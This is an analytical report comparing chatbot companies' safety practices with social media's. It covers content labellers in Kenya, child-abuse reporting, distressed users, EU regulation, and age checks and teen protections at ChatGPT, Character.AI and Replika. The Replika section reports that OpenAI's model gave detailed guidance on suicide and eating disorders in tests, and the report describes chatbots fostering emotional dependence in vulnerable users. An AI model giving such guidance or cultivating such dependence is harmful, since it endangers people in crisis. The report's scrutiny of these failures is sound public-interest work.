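Some of the people who labelled text for OpenAI worked in Nairobi for Sama, a San Francisco-based outsourcing firm. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, starting in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered overheads and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour.

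Employees said they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the number at 70. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene involving a child. They described counselling sessions as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty, and that Sama was responsible for managing pay and mental health support.

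Markov and colleagues write that counsellors vetted their labellers, who could opt out at any time. The researchers don't name their contractors, so they may be describing workers other than Sama's. But OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees had contributed to the detection tool it eventually built into ChatGPT.

This way of organising the work carried over from social media almost unchanged, along with its harms. Sama also employed moderators for Facebook in Nairobi, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. The danger was known by then, because in May 2020 Facebook had agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. OpenAI learned from the platforms that it needed people to read the worst material, but it seems to have learned much less about how to look after them.

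In February 2022 Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for a separate OpenAI project, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said this was a miscommunication and that it had never opened the files. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned. Four employees told Perrigo that managers gave another reason for the cancellation, TIME's February exposé of Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid tasks, and others lost their jobs.

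OpenAI's text-labelling contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and it did not pay the full amount. Labelling is only part of the cost of a classifier, but the figure suggests that this safeguard was not a major expense for OpenAI.

### What Dave Willner brought with him

Willner is the best-documented personal link between Facebook's rules and OpenAI's. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's biography, *Dave Willner*, he joined Facebook in 2008 to help users reset their passwords. He became one of its original moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies and built the team that maintains them. He left in 2013 and later ran community policy at Airbnb. He began advising OpenAI in 2021 and then became its first head of trust and safety.

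NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* dates Dave Willner's appointment to February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. So OpenAI had an experienced rule-writer in charge of trust and safety before it had a mass audience, whereas Facebook's moderators had to work out their rules while the site was growing fast. Willner announced his departure in July 2023, citing the job's demands on his family. He has since co-founded Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*.

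He is more likely to have influenced the usage rules and their enforcement than the classifier, though the public record doesn't show which rules he wrote. OpenAI's contracts with Sama date from late 2021, before he took charge, though he may already have been a consultant. Markov and colleagues neither list him as an author nor thank him. He also left Facebook before the worst of the events in Myanmar and before the Haugen leak, so his inside experience was of building a rulebook, and he would have had to learn about the later failures from outside.

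### Child abuse imagery

The search for child abuse imagery has carried over to chatbots more fully than any other moderation practice. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) explains that American companies must report suspected material to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. NCMEC passes the reports to the police. The law does not require companies to search for the material, so they do this voluntarily.

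Companies search for child sexual abuse material largely by using hashes, the digital fingerprints of known files. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to a shared list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes of known material and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection charity, to look for uncatalogued images. It reports both uploads of this material and requests for it, and bans the accounts involved. It also applies a filter from NCMEC's Take It Down service, which lets people ask platforms to block explicit pictures taken of them before they turned 18.

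OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points outside developers to Meta's PDQ and YouTube's CSAI Match, hash-matching tools that the platforms developed to screen their own uploads. Hash matching therefore counts as "transferred", although the legal duty to report child sexual abuse material would have given any company some reason to adopt it.

OpenAI made 947 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* puts the number for the first half of 2026 at 126,597. OpenAI notes in its 2025 figures that several reports may concern one user or one file, and that the total includes follow-up reports, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders. A company that improves its software or changes its criteria can also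 report more even if its users behave the same way. Abuse on OpenAI's products is unlikely to have grown almost eightyfold in a year, so the company was probably missing or not reporting a good deal of it in early 2024.

Meta still accounts for far more, with nearly 11 million reports in 2025, though many lacked the information investigators needed (The Washington Times, 2026). Reports from some chatbot companies have the same problem. NCMEC lists twelve companies for which more than half of the reports in 2025 did not contain enough information to establish where the offence took place. They include Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. NCMEC saw significant improvement from xAI in early 2026 but mentions none from Character Technologies. Amazon, which is also on the list, sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected material in AI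 training data, and none offered a usable lead on an offender or a victim.

Chatbots and image generators can also produce new abuse material, which can't be detected by checking against lists of known files. In April 2024, Thorn (2024) announced that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to principles on this problem. They promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models could produce it, and publish their progress. OpenAI (2024) announced its own commitment on 23 April. The image company Invoke joined in July, bringing the number of signatories to eleven. Character Technologies and xAI were not among them.

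These promises are weaker evidence of learning than OpenAI's classifier. They came seventeen months after ChatGPT's release and four months after Stanford researchers reported finding abuse images in a large public dataset used to train image generators. A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) credited the companies with blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts to create harmful content, but the companies had supplied the data and Thorn had not verified it. Thorn found that ordinary filters for adult content could miss signs specific to child abuse, and said more outside testing was needed. It also complained that people could too easily find chatbots with adult personas that engage sexually with children.

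### Why OpenAI missed users in distress

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

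Self-harm had been one of the classifier's five categories since 2022, but that category covers text that describes self-harm graphically or supports it. It is suited to stopping a chatbot from recommending starvation as a diet. If a man writes that nobody would miss him, his message breaks no rule and might not score highly. Because the classifier scores one text at a time, it also doesn't detect that he has come back every night for a month.

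The investigators' list looks much like what a platform's security team would have worried about in 2018, after the Russian advertisements and the Cambridge Analytica affair. It left out monitoring for suicide risk, which platforms had been doing for years. Facebook started using software in 2017 to find posts and live videos from people who seemed suicidal, so that reviewers could offer help or contact the emergency services, but OpenAI did not follow this precedent.

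OpenAI had also seen warning signs with its own technology. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Replika was using an OpenAI model to power its artificial friends. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote online that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some staff thought supplying Replika was too risky, while others argued adults should be free to do as they liked. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

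OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. The ban was a typical platform remedy because it prohibited a type of content. It did not address the problem that had alarmed Krueger, that vulnerable people were coming to rely on a chatbot. Some people who worked on moderation still remembered the warning. Adler co-wrote the 2022 classifier paper, and Krueger is named in its acknowledgments.

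In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders began receiving strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to it. Nine went to hospital and three died. By June, OpenAI was working on protecting vulnerable users. It went further after the parents of a teenager who was among the dead sued in August, and by November it was searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm and alerting parents in some cases. The verdict on this monitoring is "adopted under pressure", though the pressure came from users and journalists as well as the courts.

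When OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations later in 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that amounts to 560,000, a group that a company looking only at percentages can easily overlook. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms, since some of these people would have been ill anyway.

The newer safeguards work better on single messages than on long conversations. A Stanford team led by the psychiatrist Nina Vasan found that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was better than its predecessor at recognising mental health problems, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made meaningful improvements in this area. Some users will dislike closer monitoring, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post in public, and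 a company that looks for signs of despair has to analyse those messages.

### Who can check a private conversation?

Outsiders might have noticed the problem before the emails arrived if they had been able to study ChatGPT conversations. Researchers could at least collect public posts from social media. Because chats are private, an outside auditor must ask people to donate their conversations, as Belli points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026). Collecting chats this way is slow, and the people who volunteer may not resemble those most at risk.

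Belli helped found Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning in 2017, when platforms were starting to give researchers access. That access was voluntary, and the companies later withdrew much of it. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Belli thinks chatbot companies now ask for the same trust. They choose the tests, define what counts as harmful and publish the results. He argues that even the main laws on AI testing, in the EU and California, rely mostly on companies assessing themselves.

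He would prefer something closer to European food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities take samples. The comparison is good on who should do the checking but less good on what they would check for, because inspectors can measure the bacteria in a cheese but have no comparable measure of how much reassurance a lonely person should get from a chatbot. Regulators could still start with narrower questions, such as how often a model gives instructions for suicide after two hours of conversation.

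Outside tests like the one Vasan's team ran can't show how many real users are in distress or what happens to them afterwards. Only the company has the records to find that out.

Paolo Carozza and Suzanne Nossel sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created after the scandals over Myanmar and election interference to review its moderation decisions. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025), they recommend that chatbot users be able to object to false or harmful answers, get a reply, and reach a person in severe cases. They also want companies to bring in extra human expertise during wars and disasters, and to base limits on expression on international human rights law, as the board does.

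They also call the chatbot companies' rules "paper-thin". Meta's social media rules run to roughly 80 pages, while its AI use policy is just over three pages and OpenAI's guidelines are just over 1,000 words. But length is a crude measure, because OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a separate, far longer public document, the Model Spec, and much of what a platform would write down for its moderators goes into a chatbot's training. The demand for appeals is more persuasive, because training that works well on average does little for a user whom a chatbot has defamed.

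In October 2025 OpenAI set up a council of outside experts on mental health and on how people interact with computers. Carozza and Nossel complain that its advice is non-binding and that all its members are from North America apart from one Briton, although people in more than 150 countries use OpenAI's products. Events that month give their doubts some support. Altman announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The company had not yet asked the council how this might affect users' well-being, though it said it would.

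Carozza and Nossel have an interest here, since they belong to the board whose model they recommend, and they praise Meta for creating it. Meta has undertaken to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, a power OpenAI's council lacks. On wider policy, the board can only advise, like the council. Meta set up the board after the damage in Myanmar. Both companies turned to outside experts after people had been hurt, so OpenAI's council counts as "adopted under pressure".

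### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU will soon make some outside checking compulsory. The Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, puts the heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the bloc. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this group (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had disclosed that about 159 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search function.

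OpenAI must assess each year the risks the service poses to minors, to users' mental and physical well-being, and to elections, among other things. It must submit to independent audits and share data with regulators and approved researchers. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The duties apply from January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), so nobody yet knows how much the audits will uncover.

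It is also unclear how much the audits will cover. The Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, and calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because people also use it to talk. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. If OpenAI disputes that reading and wins, the audits could cover how ChatGPT ranks news sites but not the conversations that led to the lawsuits.

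The rules on data access raise a similar difficulty. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks, and the charity AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers are entitled only to publicly accessible data, which includes millions of posts on a social platform but very little on ChatGPT. Studies of distressed users will therefore depend on vetted access, and on whether anyone can share such intimate records without exposing the people who wrote them.

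## How were children protected when the first chatbots launched?

Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI had software for catching sexual content and an experienced head of trust and safety, but it had no system for checking whether a user was a child. Italy's privacy regulator found the same about Replika, and a coalition of American states alleges something similar about Character.AI. None of the three companies ran a social network, so they lacked the years of account data that Snap and Meta could use to guess a user's age when adding chatbots to their apps.

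### Where the age of 13 comes from

The usual minimum age online, 13, comes from US privacy law and has little to do with research on child development. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1998, requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. The requirement applies to services aimed at young children and to any other service that actually knows a user is that young. Getting consent is slow and expensive, so most platforms banned younger children in their terms of use instead. The law also gave general services a reason not to check ages, since they didn't need consent if they never learned that a user was under 13. According to Keller Rohrback's *TikTok Child Privacy Investigation*, the US government alleges that TikTok knowingly let children under 13 open accounts without their parents' consent, in breach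 of a 2019 court order.

Facebook began with a stronger barrier than any of the three chatbots, though not for safety reasons. In 2004 it admitted only people with a college email address, which made the site feel exclusive and happened to keep out nearly all children. It let in high school pupils in 2005 and anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. From then on it relied on the birth date new users typed in. Instagram had the same minimum age but did not ask for a birth date until 2019.

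By 2022, any chatbot company that copied the social media platforms' minimum age must have known that the rule did not keep children out. When Facebook defended its plan for a children's Instagram in 2021, it argued that under-13s were already online.

### Replika's rule against minors

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017. It marketed the chatbot as a "virtual friend" that could improve users' emotional wellbeing, according to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025). The clearest record of Replika's protections dates from February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated after press reports about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

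By then, app stores listed Replika as suitable for people aged 17 and over, and Luka said that it excluded minors. But the app did not check ages and, according to Allen & Overy's *Garante restricts personal data processing by an AI chatbot*, did not restrict even users who declared that they were under age. The second failure is harder to excuse, because age checks cost money and can annoy adults, while restricting a user who says she is fifteen requires no special technology.

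Replika probably launched in 2017 without an age check if it had none in 2023, unless Luka removed one in between. It would be unfair to judge the launch very harshly, because the backlash against social media was only beginning, the Haugen leak was four years away, and chatbots were far less fluent than they are now. But by 2023, Luka had more than five years to notice who was using its product. Its record on excluding minors at that point fits "claimed but not applied" and is close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

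On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It could do this because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to have a legal basis for handling personal data. Luka could not rely on its contracts with minors, because children cannot make binding contracts under Italian law (IAPP, *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*). In June 2023 a second decision set out the changes Luka had to make, including adding an age gate (a screen that asks users their age before letting them in) to its registration pages.

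In April 2025, more than two years after a regulator had blocked the app over risks to children, the Garante fined its maker, Luka, €5 million. The Garante had also tested the age check that Luka had added since 2023 and found it still deficient in several respects, according to its *AI* press release.

### Character.AI's young users

Character.AI launched on the web on 16 September 2022 and as a phone app in May 2023. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release publicly at the time. In a January 2026 complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) quotes Shazeer as saying in a 2023 interview that large companies worried about launching products that "can say anything" and that a startup could move faster.

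Until late 2025, Character.AI admitted users aged 13 and over, according to *Character.AI Lawsuits*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Class Law Group. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*, which draws on court filings, reports that the app was rated 12+ in the app store until July 2024. This rating was less lax than it looks, because Apple then had no category between 12+ and 17+. But the company could have chosen 17+, and the lower rating indicated to parents that the app was suitable for a child starting secondary school.

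Some of the characters would have appealed to children, such as the chatbots based on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* mentioned in Kentucky's complaint. By early 2024 the company had published rules against pornography, the sexual exploitation of minors and the glorification of self-harm, but the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that its filters were inadequate. Until December 2024, users who gave an age under 18 could talk to the same range of characters as adults. Parents had no tool for supervising their children until March 2025, two and a half years after launch. Even then they could see only which characters a child talked to and for how long.

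The best figures on Character.AI's young users come from a notice that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed in October 2026, when the company was in bankruptcy. Citing Kentucky's complaint, the states claim that the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by 13 March 2025, and that more than 2.1 million of these, roughly one in ten, had a declared age under 18 (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They also allege that minors used the product widely "without adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025", and that the company probably classed much of the minors' data as adults' data.

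These are allegations, and the notice includes no reply from the company. The figures are also for accounts, and one teenager may have several. Still, the number of declared minors is probably too low a measure of children's use, because children have more reason to overstate their age than adults have to understate theirs. If one in twenty of the other 19.5 million accounts belonged to a child who had entered a false date of birth, the total number of children's accounts would be about 3.1 million.

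If the states are right, Character.AI's own records contained two million accounts whose owners had said they were minors, so the company would find it hard to say that it did not know children were using its service. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* noted that when the company promised parental controls and stronger filters, it did not promise age verification. The verdict on age assurance at launch is "not attempted". The company's later assurances that it took safety seriously might justify "claimed but not applied", but that depends largely on allegations that no court has yet tested.

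### ChatGPT's filters for everyone

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a website. It had no phone app until the following May, so at first it had no app store age rating. The fullest account of its early protections for children is the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the final decision on ChatGPT by the Garante, the Italian regulator. Under the terms in force in March 2023, users had to be at least 13, and those under 18 needed a parent's permission. OpenAI checked neither condition when people registered. Since launch, its privacy policy had included an email address for anyone who wanted to report that they believed a child under 13 had submitted personal information.

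ChatGPT's limits on content were much better developed. OpenAI told the Garante that it had removed erotic and illegal material from its training data, and that its refusal training and classifiers applied to users of every age. Children can't get around such limits by lying about their age, as they can with an age gate, if adults get the same filtered service. But a reply that is acceptable for an adult can still be wrong for a 13-year-old.

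The table compares the three products. Where the record does not reach back to launch, it gives the date of the evidence.

| | Replika (2017) | Character.AI (September 2022) | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | Minors excluded, according to Luka in 2023 | 13 | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 (March 2023) |
| Age check | None (February 2023) | Inadequate until 2025, the states allege | None until April 2023 |
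| App store rating | 17+ (2023) | No app until May 2023, then 12+ until July 2024 | No app until May 2023 |
| Content limits for minors | No restrictions even for declared minors (February 2023) | Same characters as adults until December 2024 | Same filters as adults |
| Parental tools | None among the Garante's findings | None until March 2025 | None until September 2025 |
| Knowledge of young users | Some users declared themselves minors | 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18 by March 2025, the states allege | No age data from registration checks |

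Character.AI and ChatGPT did slightly better at protecting children than Instagram had at the same age. They took between two and three years to give parents supervision tools, while Instagram took more than eleven. ChatGPT also launched with automatic filters that Facebook and Instagram lacked in their early years. But the chatbot companies could draw on the social media platforms' experience, and at the simplest task, finding out which users were children, they started no further along than Facebook had been in 2006.

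### How Italy got an age gate for ChatGPT

The Garante's case against ChatGPT started with a data leak. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante opened an inquiry and noticed other problems, including that nothing stopped young children from registering and getting answers unsuited to their age. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

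On 11 April the regulator offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, two of which concerned age. By the end of April OpenAI had to add an age gate for all users in Italy, including existing ones. By the end of May it had to submit a plan for a stronger system to keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent, and it had to have that system working by 30 September.

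OpenAI reported on 28 April that the age gate was ready. New users now had to enter a date of birth, and the system refused anyone under 13. Those between 13 and 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. Existing users only had to declare that they met the conditions. The gate was weaker than the order required, because it should have turned away everyone who declared an age under 18. The Garante still counted the gate in OpenAI's favour when it later set the fine.

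For the stronger check OpenAI first listed five possibilities, among them Italy's public digital identity system, and pointed out that Europe had no agreed standard. The Garante replied that the choice was the company's. In September OpenAI hired Yoti, a firm that specialises in age checks, and after a short trial it settled on three methods:

- Yoti estimates the user's age from a selfie and then deletes the picture.
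- The user scans a passport, driving licence or identity card.
- The user authorises a temporary charge of £0.30 on a credit card in their own name.

Yoti passed OpenAI only the result and a session number, so OpenAI never saw the documents. This partly answers the complaint that age checks destroy privacy, although users still had to trust Yoti. According to OpenAI, Yoti's estimates from selfies had an error of 1.79 years. They are accurate enough to stop most nine-year-olds, but not to reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

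At the time, OpenAI had adopted this system only for users in Italy. Within six months of the order, it had found a supplier, signed a contract and assessed the privacy risks, so the technology was available. If OpenAI had drawn a general lesson about children, it would have had some reason to use the system in other countries too. This report classes both the gate and the Yoti checks as "adopted under pressure".

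### The fines and the appeals

OpenAI told the Garante that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required it to verify ages, and that it had gone beyond normal market practice by doing so. The second claim was probably true, which suggests that age checks were weak across the market. The regulator based its answer on OpenAI's own terms. OpenAI justified handling users' data by its contract with them, and for a 15-year-old that contract depended on a parent's permission. OpenAI had never checked for that permission, so it could not show that the contract was valid.

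This reasoning is sound, but it concerns only contracts and data. A chatbot company could satisfy it by getting a parent's signature and still let the chatbot tell the child almost anything.

In a decision dated 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €9 million was for three linked violations, including the missing age check. The most serious of the three was poor transparency. Another €5.68 million was for failing to run a public information campaign as ordered, and €320,000 was for not reporting the data leak to the Garante. The share of the fine for the missing age check is unknown and may be small.

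On OpenAI's appeal, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator on cross-border matters. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, four days after the leak, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought its charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that recognition, but the judge held that any case still open at that point should have gone to the Irish regulator.

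OpenAI had appealed on ten grounds, including one against the finding on age checks. The judge accepted the first and did not examine the others. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) misleadingly describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out, the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The day after the judgment, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. The fine is gone, but the finding that ChatGPT had no age check before 30 March 2023 remains good evidence. OpenAI argued that the law did not require a check, rather than claiming to have had one.

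Luka has also appealed. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which imposed the €5 million fine, carries a notice that the appeal is pending. OpenAI's successful argument would help Luka only if Luka also had an establishment elsewhere in the EU before the Garante decided its case.

### How long does "research preview" last as an excuse?

OpenAI explained these gaps by saying it had never meant to launch a major consumer product. It told the Garante that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, to collect feedback from a varied group of users, and had not foreseen its popularity. At first the interface was available only in English. In early 2023 the company had fewer than 400 employees, who suddenly had to answer questions from data protection authorities in many countries. OpenAI also stressed that ChatGPT was not a social network, did not profile its users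 and was not aimed at minors.

Much of this is believable, since ChatGPT kept crashing, and a company that expected 100 million users would presumably have bought enough computing power for them. The Garante still rejected the argument, holding that a company must comply with the law before it starts processing people's data, whether or not the product succeeds, and that a shortage of staff is no defence. That is a reasonable legal rule, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had failed to learn from social media. A small team that sincerely expected a modest audience of researchers and enthusiasts might well have put off thinking about children.

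The dates suggest that the excuse did not hold for long. On 11 January 2023, six weeks after launch, OpenAI and its outside lawyers began a formal assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks. On 1 February the company began selling subscriptions, which made it hard to describe ChatGPT as merely a preview, even if the charge was partly meant to cope with demand. By 14 March its terms explicitly provided for users between 13 and 17, so it could no longer claim to be surprised that teenagers were using ChatGPT. Yet it did nothing to check their ages until the Garante stepped in. Once ordered to add an age gate, OpenAI did so in 17 days.

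Surprise at the number of users is a fairly good excuse for December 2022 and a poor one by March 2023. It never excused everything, because a company that didn't foresee how many people would use its product could still expect some of them to be children, and a free website that would write a school essay on request was likely to attract pupils.

The lack of a date-of-birth box that winter may have made little difference to who used ChatGPT, because it would not have kept out many determined children. Parental supervision tools might have mattered more, and the unexpected rush of users in 2022 cannot explain why OpenAI took until September 2025 to introduce them.

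Character.AI's founders also described their product as an experiment. In January 2023, according to the Kentucky Attorney General, Shazeer compared the work to alchemy and said he enjoyed releasing something and letting people "use it however they want". By May, the company was selling a monthly subscription. It did not announce that it would start identifying which users were minors until October 2025, more than three years after launch.

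## How soon did teen protections arrive, and do they work?

Character.AI and OpenAI added protections for teenagers in quick succession in 2025 and 2026. Several closely resemble features Instagram already had, but others had no precedent because social media feeds don't converse with users.

| Protection | Arrived | Closest precedent on social media |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls | September 2025 | Instagram's supervision tools, March 2022 |
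| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT's behaviour rules for under-18s | December 2025, stricter from August 2026 | None |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | January 2026 | Meta's software for finding teenagers who claim to be adults |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Instagram's Teen Accounts, September 2024 |

### Controls for parents

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent and a teenager link their accounts by one sending an invitation and the other accepting it. The parent can then set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, the parent can also turn off voice mode, image generation, the chatbot's memory and the use of chats for training. Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, but their parents are notified.

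Instagram's supervision tools also work by invitation and let parents limit when a child uses the app. OpenAI's alerts go further. According to Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may be in danger, and a small team of reviewers decides whether to send the parent a warning, which does not include the conversation.

The controls are easy to avoid. Consumer Reports pointed out that a child can open a second account with another email address, or use ChatGPT without logging in. Stephen Balkam, founder of the Family Online Safety Institute, called the new features "a kind of retrofitting". They came a month after a bereaved family's lawsuit, so this report judges that they were adopted under pressure.

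### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

Parental controls do nothing for teenagers whose parents never link an account. For them, OpenAI relies on age prediction. A machine-learning model estimates a user's age from the age they gave, how old the account is, what time of day they use it and what they talk about, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a product test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the American non-profit Common Sense Media. If the model estimates that a user is probably under 18, the account moves to the teen version. Adults moved by mistake can switch back by proving their age to an outside company.

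This approach spares most adults from showing a document, but a company can usually catch more teenagers only by wrongly flagging more adults. OpenAI has not published its real rates, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers who have claimed to be adults, and that the model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 900 real adults. Then 45 adults would have to prove their age, and ten teenagers would remain in the adult version. On a service with a billion users, that would be ten million teenagers.

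### Rules against acting like a friend

In December 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on how its models should treat under-18s, and it tightened that section the following August. In addition to blocking sexual role-play, the chatbot should now avoid using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that the model shouldn't call itself a friend (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

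That August 18 announcement launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combines these rules with study tools, break reminders and an additional parental alert for eating disorders. It is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings, rather than a separate model, that OpenAI applies to any account whose owner is, or seems to be, between 13 and 17. The automatic placement is similar to Meta's approach on Instagram, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). Automatic placement also addresses a weakness of the 2025 controls, since teenagers get most of the protections even if their parents do nothing.

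Teenagers can make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out. This setting fits poorly with the rules. A chatbot can be warm without claiming to have feelings, but a lonely 14-year-old may not notice the difference.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than OpenAI, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit until the ban took full effect on 25 November. Teenagers could still use characters in more structured ways, such as making videos and stories. To identify under-18s, the company combined its own age-estimation software with an outside verification service.

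The ban is the only protection in the table that removed the product's main activity. It also spares the company from deciding how friendly a chatbot may be to a child, which OpenAI still has to do. But it works only on users the company identifies as minors, and there is little public evidence on how many teenagers stayed by passing as adults. The ban came after lawsuits, so the verdict is "adopted under pressure".

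The ban also left the old conversations in the company's files. After Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, a bidder offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and its users' chats. According to Brinsa, the deal depends on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. The chats presumably include some from the years when teenagers could still chat freely.

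### Counting the delay

Instagram opened on 6 October 2010 and introduced Teen Accounts on 17 September 2024, a little over 167 months later. The delay was 144 months counting from September 2012, when Facebook completed its purchase of Instagram. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens between 44 and 45 months after launching ChatGPT. Instagram therefore took nearly four times as long as ChatGPT, or more than three times as long counting from the purchase.

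Huamani and Ortutay (2026) write in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* that AI companies have moved "somewhat more quickly" than social media companies did, perhaps because of the growing scrutiny of social media. But a later company ought to be quicker, since it has something to copy. Instagram released its supervision tools eight months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI therefore had an example when ChatGPT launched, and took another 34 months to follow it.

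Months also give a misleading picture because ChatGPT grew so much faster.

| | Instagram | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to parental tools | 137 months | 34 months |
| Launch to teen version | 167 months | 45 months |
| Users when about 35 months old | 150 million a month | More than 700 million a week |
| Users when the teen version arrived | At least 2 billion a month | About 1 billion a week |

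Instagram took nearly four times as long as ChatGPT to introduce a teen version, but it had only about twice as many users when it did. Even that overstates the difference, because Instagram's count is monthly and includes people who don't use it every week, while ChatGPT's is weekly. In the year before its parental controls arrived, ChatGPT gained around 500 million weekly users, a total that Instagram took more than five years to reach. A few months' delay at ChatGPT in 2025 therefore affected far more people than the same delay at Instagram in 2013.

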